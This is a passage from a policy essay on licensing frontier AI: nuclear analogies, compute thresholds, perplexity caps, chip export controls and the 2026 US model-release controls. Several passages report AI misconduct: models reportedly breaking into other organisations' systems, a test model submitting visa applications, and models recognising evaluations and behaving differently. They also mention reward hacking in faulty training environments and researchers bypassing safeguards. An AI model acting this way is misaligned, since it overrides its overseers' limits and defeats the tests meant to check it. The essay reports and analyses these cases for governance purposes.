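Vaynman and Volpe are writing about agreements between rival countries. A government can inspect its own companies without revealing their secrets to an enemy, so it may be able to license AI at home even if it couldn't verify a treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited.

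Governments can also make military and civilian uses easier to tell apart, as happened by accident with the missile silos. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe suggest requiring military AI to run on separate hardware or carry technical markers that civilian AI lacks.

### Interest groups and state power

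A rival view is that licensing depends less on the features of the technology than on who has power. In this view, established companies push for licensing requirements to keep out competitors, and strong countries impose rules that keep others weak.

Several of the cases offer evidence that incumbents support controls that benefit them. Samuel Insull asked for state regulation of electricity and got exclusive territories with it. Major DNA suppliers support making screening compulsory for their rivals too. Some scholars see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a deal between the superpowers to preserve their advantage. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI companies to have similar motives. In a 2025 chapter, they propose "AI cartels" of leading countries and firms, and argue that firms would join to charge higher prices, keep access to valuable markets and get help from governments.

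But power is only part of the explanation. The White House backed the NSA for most of the 1990s, and the agency still lost control of encryption. Biologists dominated the committee that wrote the first recombinant DNA rules, yet those rules were stricter than the evidence later justified. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but argue that other countries could tolerate its inspections only because nuclear technology has so few uses.

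The two explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same result. A technology with large benefits usually creates an industry that can afford to lobby. By 1999, encryption was valuable to the whole economy, and more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax controls on it. Either fact could explain why the rules changed.

Regulation of the same technology can vary between governments and over time, and politics explains these differences better than the seven criteria do. American and European regulators treated the same engineered crops very differently. American policy on dangerous virus experiments has changed several times since 2012, though the experiments haven't become much easier or harder to control.

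The criteria are better at explaining whether controls worked than whether a government chose them. A legislature can require a license for almost any reason, but its reason doesn't change what inspectors can track. They can count nuclear fuel assemblies, but they can't find every copy of a program.

### How much five cases can prove

Five cases are too few to establish that the seven criteria caused the choices. Even if each criterion could only be high or low, there would be 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most five of them. Other explanations fit the cases just as well. For example, governments may license technologies that have frightened them. Nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens have the strictest licenses, and they are also the two that people had already used as weapons.

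The choice of cases adds to the problem. These technologies are well known because governments argued about them, and most of the evidence comes from the United States. Vermeer chose technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them in debates about AI. Vaynman and Volpe avoided this selection by trying to include every modern weapons technology, so they can say little about technologies that aren't weapons.

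Chemical weapons, which are not one of the five cases, offer a modest test of the criteria. The hazard is large and the weapons require particular ingredients, but the chemical industry is widespread. The criteria would suggest controlling specific chemicals and leaving most others free. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 broadly does this, through lists of chemicals and inspections of some ordinary factories. Interest groups also influenced the details, as chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

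No test can show what would have happened under a different choice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports the same concern among the scholars. They had only one atomic age to study and couldn't see how it would have gone under other policies. For plutonium, *L* in the formula is the harm that would have followed if anyone could buy it, which nobody has observed.

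### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

People have compared AI to more than fifty things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Sam Altman has suggested both an international inspectorate, which would check on governments, and an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses companies.

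Supporters of comparing AI to nuclear technology emphasize how much harm both could do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) uses the comparison to argue for clear federal rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a closer match between nuclear material and the advanced chips that run AI, because the chips come from a few suppliers and inspectors can count them. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border.

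Gibbons cites an argument from *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful general-purpose technology. The nearest equivalent may be the 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb, but someone who downloads an AI model's weights gets a working system, not just a description of one.

Hatz defends the comparison on more limited grounds, arguing that it can be useful even if it isn't close. For example, studying why nuclear inspections wouldn't work for software can save governments from copying them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws from nuclear verification the lesson not to plan only for the worst case. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) treats governing AI within countries as more urgent than negotiating international arrangements.

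*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one changes how others treat that country. But AI's strategic value, like that of aircraft carriers or engines, rises gradually with performance, so a country with a slightly worse model still gets most of the benefit. They add that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium.

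This objection matters for licensing because it affects *e*. Suppose a licensed model could cause harm of 100, but a slightly weaker model that anyone can get could cause 90. Even a perfect license for the stronger model would prevent only 10, which is the case worth −15 in the earlier example. If the weaker model could cause only 20, the license could prevent up to 80 and might be worth +55. The gap is enormous for nuclear weapons because ordinary explosives are a poor substitute.

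Gradual improvement doesn't rule out licensing, however. Nuclear regulators set thresholds by the gram, and the lines between their categories are partly arbitrary. A gradual change can also have a sudden effect. Each extra bit makes an encryption key twice as hard to find, but an agency that could read messages with 40-bit keys couldn't read those with 128-bit keys. Similarly, an AI model might suddenly become able to guide an amateur through making a weapon while its general abilities were improving steadily. The relevant gap would then be in that one ability, and it could be wide even between two models that are close overall.

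Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, an unproven concept. But they accept that it might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value more like the bomb's. A license might then prevent much more harm, as long as nobody outside its reach could build the same thing.

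## Measuring AI models and controlling chips

A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium, and 8 kg is enough for a bomb no matter who owns it. AI has no quantity that indicates danger so directly, since a harmless model and a dangerous one can take up the same amount of disk space. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to measure training compute.

### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The table draws on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington research organization.

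| Law | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10²³ operations | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ operations | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | For developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or more: a published safety framework, risk assessment, incident reports (usually within 15 days), whistleblower protection |
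| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | For developers of the same size: a published safety framework, risk assessment, incident reports within 72 hours |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission to train or release a model. They most resemble registration, or a general license with conditions. In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California legislators considered a similar power for smaller developers, but the attorney general would have needed a new law each time, and they dropped the idea.

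California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so it covers far fewer models. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These counts are estimates because the leading developers usually keep their training compute secret.

### Working out a model's compute

For a model whose developer publishes its size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can make the estimate:

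*C ≈ 6 × N × D*.

*N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

The largest version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under the American one.

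The hardware gives a second estimate. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the total was about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 16% more than the first estimate. An inspector could compare the two figures much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with the nuclear material it holds.

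The method is much cruder than weighing plutonium, though. The two estimates for Llama differ by about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek needed to pretrain its V3 model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Both Llama estimates also depend on figures that Meta supplied.

### Why the thresholds age

DeepSeek released V3 five months after Llama 3.1 came out. V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek reported and took less than a tenth of the compute to train. The European compute threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 but not V3.

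Better algorithms are one reason. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months), which means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. At this rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 28 months, with a range of 18 to 43 months across the confidence interval.

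Progress in 2026 may have been faster, because that estimate came before the current generation of models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. He attributed many recent gains to algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for better ones, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

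Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. This is what users pay to run models, which also depends on chip prices, competition and how efficiently companies serve their customers. Legislators therefore can't use the estimate to predict how fast a training threshold will go out of date.

Distillation weakens the thresholds further. If a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and then 10²⁴ to train a small one on its answers, the small model can gain much of the large one's ability while its own operation count stays low. An early version of New York's bill explicitly covered distilled models. Legislators removed the reference, and CSIS thinks this was probably because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

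Training has changed too. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. A law can include this compute in the total, as California's does for a developer's later changes to a model.

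A count of the computation used to train a model excludes the computation done each time the model is used. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ operations and five million tokens of reasoning take 10¹⁸. The longer run may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, even though the weights are identical. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the laws then in preparation were largely based on the assumption that ability came from scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning.

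The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. But a lower threshold also covers more models that used a lot of compute and gained little capability from it. If Ho's rate holds, legislators would also have to lower it again in a little over two years.

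### Testing abilities instead

A law could instead apply to any model that testing shows has a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. It would then cover small models that are dangerous and exempt large ones that are harmless.

A model can't be tested until it exists, and by then somebody could steal its weights. But a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. The two triggers therefore work better in sequence than as alternatives. Regulators can use compute to decide which models must be tested, then use the test results to decide what happens next. European law already takes the first step by requiring developers to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

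Tests can also miss abilities that show up rarely. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt. Testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of never seeing a success (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a user who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to get at least one. Users may also find better prompts or connect the model to tools that the testers didn't have. A negative result shows only that those testers couldn't get the model to do the task in the time they had.

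The harder problem is that a model may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected test conditions and reduced pollution only then. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave leading models records of both tests and ordinary use, and the best model told them apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve.

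A regulator can make tests harder to recognize or prepare for by keeping them secret, as the US executive order of June 2026 does with a classified benchmark. Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to challenge a result.

Legislators haven't agreed on who should do the testing either. According to CSIS, California and New York both removed a requirement for outside evaluators before their laws passed, while Illinois kept one in the bill it approved in 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluation but exempts developers who can't find a qualified evaluator or whose model is similar to one already considered safe.

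### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure on November 22. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over *n* tokens is

*L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *eᴸ*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better.

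OpenAI measures this on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 over the same range. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior. In a November 30 essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits.

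Models may be approaching that level quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that some of the acceleration could be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

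Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the figures behind them.

First, loss does not reflect anything done to a model after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a general index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

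Second, a developer could change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the humorous example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. A model that practices on a badly designed task can learn to get the reward in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

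Companies' scores aren't comparable either. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company's software cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 150, the first reports a loss of 0.90 per token and the second 0.60. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a common text that none of them had trained on.

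The proposal holds up better against these objections if perplexity is one of several measures rather than the only limit. Pachocki himself wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and acknowledged that a perplexity limit misses progress made after pretraining. Ivanov tried to measure how much it misses in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap would slow progress by about half at most.

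Kaplan would also track overall ability, how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside body to check the numbers. Kaplan raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises such evaluators access comparable to its own risk staff's. Until they are in place, outsiders have to trust the numbers each company reports.

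### Chips as the bottleneck

Chips are easier to count than a model's abilities. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Sastry and colleagues, whom Kembery quotes, call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable."

The compute thresholds can be converted into numbers of chips and the power they draw. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time takes about 32,000 of them. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. A government could find such a site from its electricity supply alone. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, so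 its site would not stand out among ordinary data centers.

That is why McCandlish's statement worried people who want international limits on AI. In an online post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that one plan allowed algorithmic advances to become public because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If companies can train frontier models with less than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would need to watch smaller clusters too. Another commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more.

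The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The first rule limited chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with each other. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that this limit was easy to get around and that officials underestimated how far a company could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip with slower connections, for China. Officials restricted its sale in October 2023, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s the following year. China's own chipmaking also advanced, and in September 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor was well beyond what the controls were supposed to allow Chinese factories to make.

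Other Chinese buyers went through intermediaries. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the company iFlytek rented access to restricted Nvidia chips from third parties. Smuggling is harder to measure, and one 2025 estimate has a range that nuclear inspectors would consider too wide to be useful. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

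Smuggled and rented chips cost more, arrive late and come without the manufacturer's support, so these leaks don't show that the controls failed. American policy has also been inconsistent. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set terms for licensed chip sales to China, including a cap on shipments of each product at 50% of the volume shipped to American customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that sales of one such chip, the H200, will help China build better frontier models.

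### The rule on renting chips

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that they needed a license to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. That covered chips the subsidiary would own but not chips it rented from someone else. Many people doubted that BIS had authority over renting at all, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to grant that authority.

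The administration acted without waiting for the bill to become law. BIS (2026) released a rule in November that, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. It took effect on November 19. The rule licenses the chips rather than the rental. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the data center takes on such customers later. Data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

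Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one data center or across several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is handling. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

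At 40% of top speed, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations and just over a year for one of 10²⁵, but only four months to repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3. At an average of a tenth of their top speed, they could also run about 7,600 copies of an existing model with 100 billion active parameters at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. The limit therefore restricts the training of new frontier models much more than the use of existing ones. Splitting the work among unlinked data centers to get around the limit would work poorly for training, which depends on fast connections between chips, but well for running separate copies of a model.

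The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repealed most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework.

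### Verifying what chips do

Officials who license a chip for export to Singapore still need to know that it stays there. One proposal is for chips to report their location, which a 2025 bill in Congress would have required. A trusted server sends a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 400 km away. A chip in China couldn't reply that quickly to a server in Singapore. But the method doesn't show who is using the chip, and a Chinese customer can rent one in Singapore and use it remotely.

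Checking the work itself is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a system with three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on.
2. The owner keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights, and inspectors repeat small sections of the run to check.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can assemble a large number in secret.

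Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run left its record on 5% of a company's chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The sample is useful only if it is drawn from all the company's chips, so the tracking is essential. The median smuggling estimate is 140,000 chips. That many H100s in one place, running at 40% of top speed, could finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in about three weeks, though the smuggled chips were of various types and went to many buyers.

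## Closed frontier models and the US release controls of 2026

The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer or switch the model off, so an agency could enforce a license through a single company. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license models above a certain level of ability and revoke the license of any developer that broke its safety rules. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent licensing body that would require testing before release and incident reports.

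Congress never enacted the framework. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In June 2026, OpenAI was holding back its newest model until the government cleared it.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The Information reported that the company shared it with selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, gave security professionals fuller use of OpenAI's models once they verified their identity.

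Programs like these are private licenses. The developer picks who gets in, sets conditions, monitors how people use the model and can close their accounts. The aim is to let defenders repair their software before attackers get an equally good tool. If the partners fix 3% of the remaining flaws in their software each day, they will have fixed about a third after 13 days and 60% after 30 (1 − 0.97³⁰). A small hospital outside the program benefits only if the partners repair software it also uses.

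President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director would use the benchmark to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" who would use it early. The government could have access for up to 30 days before those partners did, so the public might wait considerably longer.

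The order also says that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to the Hoover Institution, the order was a less ambitious version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the voluntary approach. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find a model's dangers. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers a new target. And because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model very good at helping people make pathogens might not be covered.

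### The June 12 letter

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models the company had just released. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person access to them, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The order's disclaimer didn't prevent this, because it applied only to one section of the order and Lutnick relied on older export laws.

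Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and freely use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer worldwide, including Americans, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. An online service typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would have cut off traveling Americans and still admitted foreigners inside the United States. Immigration status mattered too, since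 a French engineer with a green card could legally use the models but a French colleague on a temporary visa could not. Many businesses also build Anthropic's models into their own products, whose users Anthropic never deals with directly.

Even a good identity check would have left some risk. Suppose a million people in the United States use a model and 4% of them are foreigners without green cards. A check that catches 99% of those 40,000 people still admits 400. Export law allows civil penalties of more than $300,000 per violation, even for an honest mistake, so the only safe way to comply immediately was to exclude everyone. For the same reason, Netscape treated all its users alike when it limited its free browser download in the 1990s.

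With more time, a company could check users' passports, but every American user would then have to prove their nationality too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, although S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial.

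In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, did not have to approve such a letter. He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models. He said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on "a phone call."

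The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the shutdown. Some people suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a contract dispute. Publishing even part of the technical findings would have been the easiest way to address that suspicion.

### OpenAI waits for clearance

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. According to Quartz (2026), the model's preview was for 20 partners, and Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

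OpenAI announced the preview the next day and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It had agreed to the process because it thought this was the quickest route to a full release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration cleared GPT-5.6 on July 8, and OpenAI released it publicly the following day.

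Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. No law stopped OpenAI from refusing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal research organization, argues that this threat made the program voluntary in name only.

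With GPT-5.6, OpenAI acted much like an applicant for an individual license. It submitted the model, accepted conditions on who could use it and waited for an answer. But an ordinary applicant has published criteria, a deadline and usually a right to appeal, and OpenAI had none of these.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce can require licenses for exports, but it isn't clear that answering a foreigner's question exports anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this question. Under the rules, the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably qualify as a release. A customer, however, types a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the program.

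BIS's earlier statements support Anthropic's position. In 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Mayer Brown points to opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau treated remote use of software as something other than an export. The House's January bill on remote access would also have been unnecessary if the bureau already had the power to control such access.

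The government's best reply is that a foreign company could distill the model, so access might eventually transfer some of the technology. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, but the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

A narrower theory is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology, whether or not the model is. Just Security gives the example of a foreign user who gets an American model to produce code for guiding a missile. But Lutnick's letter required a license for the models as a whole and did not identify any particular kind of answer.

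The letter also cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, which applies to specific countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those countries, but it found no precedent for using the rule against all foreigners.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the letter. Because Commerce has withdrawn the requirement, the court may never decide the main question. When BIS restricted rented computing in November, it required licenses for the chips. This avoided most of the difficulty because chips are plainly goods.

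### Secret standards and public promises

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the text was still secret on October 13, and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with allied governments.

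Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but hiding the entire procedure is harder to justify. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that most of the companies that have read the rules are large. A coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers at least know when to expect a review.

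In late September, the White House announced a separate agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. It followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and reviews by independent board committees. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcing it.

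A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, and one of them is building a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

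On December 3, the six companies agreed to dates for their September promises. Each will form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold the first board reviews by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

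The two programs deal with different dangers, so a model could do well in one kind of review and badly in the other. The June order mainly addresses people using a model to attack computers. The controls in the September agreement are meant to stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

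A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. After Democrats won widely in the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional investigations. The law firm advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these matched what they told regulators. A company that advertises an audit it never carries out may be deceiving its customers, which is already illegal.

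### Review, audits, lawsuits or a ban

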